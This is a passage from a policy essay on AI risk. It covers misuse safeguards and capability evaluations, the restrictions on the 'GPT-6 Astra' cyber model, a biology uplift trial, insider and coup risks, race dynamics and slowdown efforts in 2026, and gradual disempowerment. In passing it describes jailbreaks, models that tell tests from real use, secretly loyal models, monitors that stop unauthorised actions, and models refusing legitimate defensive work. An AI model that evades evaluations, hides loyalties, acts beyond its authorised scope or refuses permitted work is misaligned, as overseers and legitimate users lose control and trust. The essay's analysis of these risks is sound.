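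Refusals and filters only work while the developer keeps the model's weights secure. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Shah and colleagues therefore want to limit how many employees can reach the weights on their own, and to have the rest work through an interface that the developer can harden. Someone may also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. The German trade magazine IT-Administrator reports in *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* that OpenAI counts such copying among the kinds of abuse that are increasing.

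Hardening targets, for example by patching the hospital's server, works no matter which model an attacker has or how they got it. DeepMind's plan also includes this kind of defence, and suggests using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly.

### Deciding when to restrict a model

Filters block some legitimate work, and identity checks shut out honest people who can't or won't complete them. It would make little sense to impose these safeguards on a model that couldn't help anyone do much damage. Developers therefore use capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do what a dangerous user would need.

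Shah and colleagues describe how this works at Google DeepMind. Analysts first identify plausible ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and the capabilities each would require. They then choose tasks that stand in for those capabilities and set a score at which misuse becomes a real possibility. If a model scores below that, the developer can argue that it is safe without safeguards because it can't help.

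If the model scores higher, the developer can no longer make that argument. It must instead show that its safeguards would hold, by asking a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to try to get around them. A real attacker might try much harder than the red team, so the team gets advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

In effect, the evaluation measures how much help a model could give, and the result determines who gets access to it. This rule is sensible, but evaluations can underestimate or overestimate that help. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability and leave the safeguards off. A model may also do well on written questions but be much less useful to someone doing lab work, in which case the developer would apply the safeguards too early.

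Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Acting on that doubt seems right, because the harm could be enormous and irreversible. But it means that extra safeguards on a model are poor evidence that the model is dangerous.

### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

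OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Astra model first because it was unsure about the model's cyber capability, and then because it had reached a firm finding. The top grade for cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is Critical. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

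On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun taking precautions, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better encryption of the model's weights. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical grade, which no model had received before.

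Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts tested Astra against a hardened browser, it found a way to run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

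OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but hold back its most advanced cyber capabilities. A small group of testers would get those first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, the company relied mainly on refusals, filters and monitoring, with stricter limits for accounts it considered higher risk. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

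That is a big improvement, but 91.5% offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can close an account after the first few. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is a good reason for OpenAI not to rely on refusals alone, and to monitor high-risk users over a longer stretch of their activity, as it now does.

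OpenAI also designed the safeguards to address the risk that Astra might take unauthorised actions without a malicious user. It trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope and added monitors that can stop the model. A developer with a model this capable needs protection against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, whichever class of risk it was first worried about.

The restrictions also affect people with legitimate reasons to use the model. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders were already getting frequent refusals from all the leading models. Vetting does not always solve this. IT-Administrator reports that in a later test of attacks on common business software, Astra refused every task even with Daybreak Blue access.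 GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version that OpenAI released in November 2026 to selected members of the Red tier, completed 95%.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on the Blue tier leave them worse off than attackers, who can use freely available models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, the limits mostly hold back defenders. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, and it deliberately does not try to block every dangerous request because that would slow down legitimate security work too much.

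### How much do models help in a laboratory?

Biological weapons are the other standard reason for access controls, and the best evidence on whether models give real help with them is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models.

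All participants could search the internet. A random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off, so a poor result cannot be due to the filters.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference is far too small to be meaningful, but AI did not provide the large boost that people might have expected from its high scores on biology benchmarks.

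The detailed results are a little more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. So the models helped people start and make more progress, but seldom helped them finish. They often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, especially for the DNA task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

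So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 times, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62 times.

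These figures allow a rough estimate of what access controls could achieve. Suppose 100 of the people who attempt such a task would succeed with the internet alone. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, 142 would succeed with it. Perfect access controls would prevent 42 of those 142 successes, or 30%. At the top of the range, where AI makes success 2.62 times as likely, they would prevent 162 of 262, or 62%. The remaining successes need no AI, so only deterrence, detection or better defences could stop them.

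This may understate the value of access controls, because AI might also increase the number of people who try. Participants with AI began more of the tasks. But the trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

The trial's results for novices using mid-2025 models make strict access controls for biology look less urgent. They are much weaker evidence about people with scientific training, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, or about current models, which reflect more than a year of further progress. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer that cannot rule out that a new model would seriously help an attacker still has reason to restrict it, but a government with a single biosecurity budget might reasonably spend more on defences that work whether or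 not an attacker uses AI.

The case for urgency is stronger in cybersecurity. A novice in a laboratory has to do the physical work themselves, and the trial suggests that advice stops helping at that stage. A model that attacks computers can do the work itself, so the user's lack of skill is much less of an obstacle. Two risks can therefore both be classed as misuse but call for different priorities.

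### Four months

A common objection is that none of these controls will last. Some developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Users then have no account that can be suspended, and they can remove any filter and retrain the model if it refuses their requests. Nobody has much control over who uses such a model, short of limiting the chips and cloud computing needed to run it.

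Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap equaled 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the same lag applied to Astra's cyber skills, anyone could download a model of that strength around January 2027.

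It may not apply, because the index combines many abilities and the gap in any one of them could be wider or narrower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That could push the date for Astra to about May 2027. The post also warns that companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is, but the lag is a matter of months either way.

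The usual reply is that a few months can be very useful to defenders. OpenAI makes this argument for Daybreak, saying that defenders should get the strongest tools before attackers have anything similar, so that they can fix as much as possible. There is some evidence that this works. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have fixes. Poland's national response team used the models to help find six flaws in the software of a brand of network router. The manufacturer released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

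The numbers have since become much larger. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the new model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI told the maintainers about 304 critical findings and proposed patches. The figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders have verified few of them. The Vanguard USA puts the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. That defence can be so cheap is encouraging, but an attacker with an equally good open-weight model might not have to pay much more.

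The head start also reaches some defenders before others. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an attack that uses it. Large companies with approved access can therefore check their own systems early, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software underneath lack that budget and may face automated attacks before they get the tools. OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. One of its researchers told reporters that it is using significant computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source code for free. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company also commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

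Whether delay is worth the trouble depends on how long the defence takes. Programmers can often write a patch in days, so four months gives them plenty of time. Installing it is slower, and a hospital may keep an old scanner running for years because replacing its software would mean replacing the scanner. Some biological defences take longer still. Four months would hardly be enough to stockpile protective equipment or fit better ventilation in public buildings, so the delay achieves less there unless the work is already under way.

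Another problem with the objection is that defenders can renew their head start. Controls on Astra may be useless by the spring of 2027, but by then defenders will presumably have first use of a stronger closed model. They lose the advantage if the gap closes or if they don't use the time, so funding access controls while neglecting hardening wastes the head start.

### When the people in charge are the danger

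So far this section has treated the developer as the one guarding the model. In insider misuse, a chief executive might use the model to take control of a country, or an elected leader might use it to stay in office for good. Such a person already has access and doesn't need to steal the weights. If the ordinary version of the model refuses to help, they may be able to order a version that doesn't refuse.

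In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. This definition leaves out cases where the developer's own leadership gives the order, since there may be no conflict with the developer's intent. These cases don't fit the plan's other risk areas either. The system is neither misaligned nor mistaken, because it does what its developer wants. The risk isn't structural by their definition, because changing one person's behaviour could have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, but this is a large omission.

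In practice, the distinction between misuse and intended use is less clear, because a company's intentions can differ from its chief executive's. If the board has adopted rules on who may use the most capable models and for what, an executive who secretly breaks them acts against the developer's intent. This is ordinary misuse, and the security staff have every right to stop it. Without such rules, nobody inside the company has clear grounds to object to the executive's use.

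Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, so a plot can fail if too few of them go along with it. If AI systems could do these jobs, and did whatever their commander intended, a small group would no longer need that cooperation.

Access controls can strengthen such a group. A restricted tier reserves the strongest capabilities for the developer and whoever it approves. When the standard model completes 1.5% of advanced cyber requests and the restricted one completes 95%, whoever controls the restricted model has a real advantage. The developer can monitor how its customers use the model, but there may be nobody monitoring the developer. OpenAI has given its cyber models to defenders including NATO and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. These are reasonable choices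 for cyber defence, but this kind of vetting will tend to favour institutions that are already powerful.

People who work on AI-enabled coups and power concentration therefore look for something to replace the check that unwilling soldiers and officials used to provide. One proposal is to divide authority so that no single person can get an unrestricted copy of a model, change its training or delete the records of its use. Several people, preferably not all reporting to the same boss, would have to approve each of these steps. A stronger version would share the capabilities themselves, so that a legislature or a court had AI about as good as the executive's. Sharing them conflicts with protection against outsiders, because every additional holder of a powerful model is another place it could leak from.

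Some people consider refusal training useless against insiders, since a chief executive can ask for a model without it. Others reply that having to ask is an obstacle. If the everyday model reliably refuses to help with a coup, a plotter must request the unrestricted version through colleagues, who can ask why. That seems right for blatant plots. It is less convincing for gradual ones, in which each request looks routine because it involves something leaders commonly do, such as stepping up surveillance of dissidents.

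Outside auditors could check for misuse that insiders might hide. They could test a model for a secret loyalty, meaning that somebody trained it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and they could inspect records of how a company uses its own models. Auditors need access to unreleased models, and someone outside the company's leadership must receive their findings.

Transparency makes it harder for a tiny group to exploit a capability that nobody else knows about. Developers could publish the rules they train their models to follow, disclose who can use the unrestricted versions, and announce when an internal model reaches a new level. OpenAI's August statement about Astra, which told the public about a capability that then existed only inside the company, is a modest example. But a company can stop making voluntary announcements when they become inconvenient, so the people most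 worried about coups would want a law requiring them.

Employees are likely to be the first to notice that something is wrong. Whistleblower protection would let them go to a regulator or a legislator without losing their jobs or facing a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. This remedy may weaken as developers hand over more of their own work to AI, because fewer people will be left who could notice a problem.

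Governments are the hardest users to control. A company's internal safeguards do little against a state that can lawfully take over the company, and securing model weights against theft doesn't stop anyone with legal authority to use them. Checks would have to come from legislatures, courts and rules on how the police and armed forces may use AI, and be in place before a leader is able to ignore them. Nobody has tested these remedies against a real attempt by a government to misuse AI, so the case for them relies on past successes and failures in stopping abuses of power.

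If two foundations put misuse first, one because it fears terrorists and the other because it fears a coup, their budgets would be quite different. The one that fears a coup might spend nothing on identity checks and most of its money on audits, disclosure laws and legal help for whistleblowers. Most of its allies would probably be people who put structural risk first.

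## Structural risk: changing incentives and institutions

Audits, disclosure laws and whistleblower protection would hinder a coup no matter who plans it, because they change what the people around the plotter can find out and do. People who put structural risk first want similar tools for situations with no plotter, where the danger comes from the pressures on everyone involved.

### Two directions

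Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe two ways such harm can arise. AI can change the environment in which people act, and that environment can change how people build and use AI.

To find how AI changes the environment in which governments and companies act, they suggest asking, for example, whether it makes defensive moves harder to tell from aggressive ones, or makes competition closer to winner-takes-all. If AI strengthens cyberattackers more than defenders, even a government that only wants to protect itself has more reason to break into a rival's networks before a crisis. A rival that finds the intruder then has more reason to escalate. Similarly, if AI gives large companies a growing advantage over small ones, monopolies may form even though nobody has misused AI or built it badly.

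Competition can also push militaries to use AI despite known risks. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He still thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. More information about accidents would not have removed that pressure.

The two effects can reinforce each other. If AI leads companies to believe that whoever comes first will take the whole market, they have more reason to cut testing, and every early release makes their rivals more afraid of losing. A government could intervene either by reducing the advantage of coming first or by penalizing companies that rush.

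### What a technical diagnosis of the Uber crash misses

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace the crash to internal and market pressure on the engineers who had disabled the emergency brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation nine months after they wrote, and its findings support part of their account but complicate the rest.

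According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, normal braking could no longer prevent it. The design ruled out emergency braking at that point and relied on the operator to step in. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the operator was looking down at a television show on her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it.

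Uber put a car with known weaknesses on a public road with few safeguards to catch its mistakes. An engineer will reasonably want better perception software. A manager will want an operator who watches the road, and the NTSB did name the operator's distraction as the probable cause. But neither remedy addresses why Uber deployed the car that way.

Automotive Fleet reported that the official reason for disabling the brake was to reduce erratic behaviour by the car. Employees told Business Insider that Uber also wanted to impress its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to take a ride around April and had reportedly considered closing the unit. Uber's cars struggled to go 13 miles without the operator stepping in, while Business Insider gives over 5,500 miles for Waymo and 1,200 for General Motors. The two reasons are compatible, since repeated unnecessary braking would have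 made a poor impression on Khosrowshahi.

Even with better software, the team would have had reason to give up some other safeguard, because it was so far behind its rivals and weeks away from a ride that could decide its future. The NTSB's chair called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions". The board addressed recommendations to Uber, but also to the federal road safety agency and to Arizona, which had done too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

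Structural pressures don't fully explain the crash, though. Waymo and General Motors competed in the same market, but the NTSB criticised only Uber's safety culture. After the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available again, which the NTSB says reduced the risk, so changing a single company did help. Uber was tempted to cut corners because of competitive pressure, and weak oversight helps explain why nobody stopped it.

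### A race between two developers

Uber's shortcuts mostly endangered people near its cars. With advanced AI, one developer's shortcuts might endanger everyone. Making a single developer more careful would then be much less useful, because another developer's shortcuts could still put everyone at risk.

Two developers each choose to be careful or to go fast. Their payoffs include private gains such as revenue and prestige, but not the catastrophe, which would harm everyone.

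| Choices | Private payoffs | Chance of shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 2% |
| One fast, one careful | 5 for the fast one, 1 for the careful one | 14% |
| Both fast | 2 each | 15% |

A developer earns 5 instead of 3 by going fast if the other is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the other also goes fast. So each goes fast whatever it expects the other to do, and both earn 2 when they could have earned 3 if both were careful. The chance of catastrophe is 15% instead of 2%.

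Suppose one of them appoints a cautious chief executive and becomes careful. Its payoff falls from 2 to 1 and its rival's rises from 2 to 5, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 14%.

That result depends on the 14% figure, which is based on the assumption that one hasty developer is enough to cause nearly all the danger. If the figure were 8.5%, converting one developer would remove half the avoidable risk, and working on developers one at a time would make sense. The 14% figure probably fits better for a system that could spread across the internet by itself, while 8.5% is closer for faults that mainly hurt a company's own customers.

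Now suppose a government charges 3 for going fast. Against a careful rival, going fast then earns 2 and care earns 3. Against a fast rival, going fast loses 1 and care earns 1. Both developers therefore choose care, the risk drops to 2%, and neither pays the charge.

A smaller charge can achieve little. At 1.5, a developer still does better by going fast if its rival is careful (3.5 against 3), but does worse if its rival is also fast (0.5 against 1). One developer will probably go fast while the other holds back, which leaves the risk at 14%. A charge of 3 that the government collects only half the time creates the same incentives, at least for companies that base their decisions on the average charge. If only one of two countries imposes the charge, the developer in the other country goes fast, and the risk is again 14%.

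The example has so far ignored the harm a catastrophe would do to the developers, whose executives would suffer from it too. Suppose each developer would lose 50 in the same units. If its rival is careful, a developer that goes fast gains 2 but adds 12 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 6, so it does better to be careful. If its rival goes fast, going fast gains 1 and adds only one percentage point of risk, an expected loss of 0.5, so it does better to go fast too. Each developer would therefore be careful if it could be sure that the other was. They need a way to check on each other, but not a charge.

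### Liability, regulation, standards and agreements

*Liability* makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, so its private payoffs include part of the loss from a catastrophe. This works well for harms a company can pay for, such as a car crash, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. If everything it owns is worth 10 in the example, the extra 12 percentage points of risk from going fast cost it only 1.2 on average, and it still gains 2. Liability for a catastrophe therefore needs support from rules that apply before the harm occurs.

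*Regulation* can penalize careless developers before anything goes wrong, by fining them for skipping tests or blocking a release. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the biggest obstacle within a country tends to be that regulators lack money and competence. An agency can't penalize the right developers if it can't tell which ones are sacrificing care for speed.

Standards define what a careful developer does, so others can check a developer's claim to be careful. They carry no penalty on their own, but a regulator can enforce them, a court can use them to judge negligence, and a customer can write them into a contract.

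Developers can also make agreements among themselves. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. This would suit companies that want to be careful but fear being the only ones. But it may conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit competition, so a government that wants such agreements may have to explicitly permit them. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) address this problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

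Agreements between states are harder because states have no authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what an effective norm requires: a common definition of the problem, consensus on what is allowed, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. States have sometimes managed this. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restrained one part of the nuclear arms race for a time.

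Monitoring is the part of arms control where AI compares worst with nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a treaty that banned one Russian missile but permitted another that looked the same from the outside. Experts built equipment that let inspectors tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement can show that an AI model is safe, because interpretability research has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors might do better by monitoring the chips that train the models. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. They suggest that countries could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness about military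 AI rather than agreed limits.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 closely resembled the race example. In February, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in the position of the example's lone careful developer would give up a lot by keeping the old pledge, and might reduce the overall danger very little.

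Many people inside the companies describe the problem the same way. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on every company and country, and says that the world lacks the tools to slow all of them together (quoted by the AI commentator Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As Zvi stresses, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That made the letter fairly easy to sign, so it is better evidence that employees understand the problem than that their employers would make sacrifices to solve it.

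Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
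2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Starting there makes sense if developers are like the pair who fear a catastrophe and only need to trust each other. But evaluators can create that trust only if a developer's rivals, or at least a regulator those rivals believe, learn of their findings.

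Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed slowing frontier AI development. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. In the race example, withholding them might not count as being careful, because a developer could keep racing in private.

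The US and Chinese governments, the two most important, were less keen on a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly. The charge had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

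On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't penalize companies for developing AI quickly. It therefore doesn't change the signatories' incentives if they care little about a catastrophe, but the auditors could do some good if the signatories fear one and distrust each other.

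At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, although smaller research projects continued. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four leading models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

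The delay is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on an accord, because Anthropic gives something up by delaying. Sceptics can still point out that the company had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, which makes a delay easier to afford and a reputation for prudence more valuable. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had already described the tension between calling for restraint and raising money to build more powerful systems.

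Amodei now also wanted a law. His outline includes risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that developers must meet before they go further, and a waiting period before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exception for safety work, but Amodei would have Congress require 60 to 90 days. The race example would predict this difference, because a company that expects to be the only careful one will accept a shorter delay than it would if its rivals also waited.

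Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that some changes need not wait for the law, because a responsible company can start a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then become more interested in those practices. In the example, this could replace the charge only if recruits and customers were worth more than 2 to a careful developer. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set the example, which encourages others to race as well. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the field. It is hard to say whether the good example outweighs the extra speed, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge.

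Others want much stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites safety experts who think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A ban amounts to an extremely high charge, so it avoids the problem of setting the charge too low. It would still have to reach developers in other countries, and somebody would have to detect violations.

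### Losing influence while every system works

A race matters because it could end in a catastrophe that nobody wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a structural risk that might never involve a single disastrous event. People would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI took over the work that those systems now need people to do.

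The argument starts with why these systems serve people as well as they do. People influence them explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible kind of influence may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies therefore have to offer what people want to buy and pay people to make it. States need taxpayers, and they also need officials and soldiers, who can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

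Suppose a company replaces its analysts with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry automates its caseworkers to save money. Young people stop training for careers they expect AI to take over, which makes the next replacement easier. Every AI system does what its owner asked, but workers now have less leverage in a strike, and the state depends less on their taxes. Countries that live on oil revenue show where this can lead, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' money has less reason to listen to them.

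Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a worse one. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

The obvious response is to use one system to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and distribute the money. That could keep people fed, but they would then depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on their taxes.

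The proposed interventions fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the loss of influence | AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major business decisions made mainly by AI, the complexity of new laws | Nobody has an outside standard for how well a society serves its members |
| Limiting AI's influence | Required human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue | The rules give up economic value, so companies and countries gain by evading them |
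| Strengthening human influence | Faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, better forecasting tools | More direct power for voters could leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural trends |
| Aligning whole systems | Basic research on how a society of people and AI systems can keep serving people | Nobody yet has a convincing picture of the goal |

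Limits on AI's influence have the same weakness as a charge that applies in only one country. If cautious countries give up growth, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The mechanism is plausible, and each step follows from incentives that already exist, but it is less clear that together they must lead to a permanent loss of control. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it had the oil. If that is the right lesson, the most urgent work is to strengthen institutions while governments still need their citizens.

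Direct evidence is scarce. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of users who give feedback may have changed.

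These results concern individuals, so they cannot show that institutions are drifting away from human control. But users rated the worrying conversations higher than average, so developers might make the problem worse by training models to please users, and so might competition for those users. Consumer choice is supposed to be one of the main ways people keep the economy serving their interests, but here it seems to work against those interests.

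### Are these remedies vague, slow or dangerous?

"Changing incentives" can mean almost anything, so funders know less about what they would be buying than they do with identity checks. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin, who favours more work on structural risk, concedes that the AI capabilities he worries about lack any obvious governance mechanism. He proposes following the example of climate science by measuring the likely causes, projecting them forward, and looking for places to intervene.

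Measurement would help, but it would not settle what to do. AI's share of the economy could rise because people were losing influence or because they had found excellent new tools, and Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell these apart as an open research question. The complaint about vagueness is therefore fair for gradual disempowerment, and it is a reason to fund research before large programmes. It applies less to remedies for racing, since a 60-day waiting period is as specific as an identity check.

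Institutions are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Lawfare similarly criticizes many bills for treating AI as a fixed technology, which means they may not cover future models.

One option is to start working on rules before they are urgently needed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended in 2019 that work on norms begin during a time of relative calm. Governments mostly did not do this, and companies and states are now negotiating in the middle of a race. Another option is to write laws that need less updating. Congress could set a minimum waiting period and let a qualified agency extend it, as Amodei proposes, without trying to describe future models in the statute. The delay would also give evaluators and legislators more time to catch up. Meanwhile, companies can agree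 on voluntary standards, though these last only as long as the companies are willing to follow them.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying Amodei has many ideas for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects large developers to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Kulveit and colleagues, who have no stake in an AI start-up, similarly warn that a state that protects people from AI gains power over them.

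Exempting companies that are far from the frontier partly addresses the worry about competitors. It protects small firms while they stay small, but a firm that grows enough to challenge the leaders will face the full cost of compliance, which the leaders can more easily afford. Public help with testing would reduce this disadvantage.

Officials can have the power to delay a model without the ability to run it, so their agency need not acquire the capabilities it is supposed to control. The agency could still abuse this power by delaying one company but not another whose owner has friends in government. The law could make that harder by applying the same waiting period to every developer above a threshold, requiring the agency to publish its reasons for any extension, and letting companies challenge extensions in court.

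## Compute policy under each class of risk

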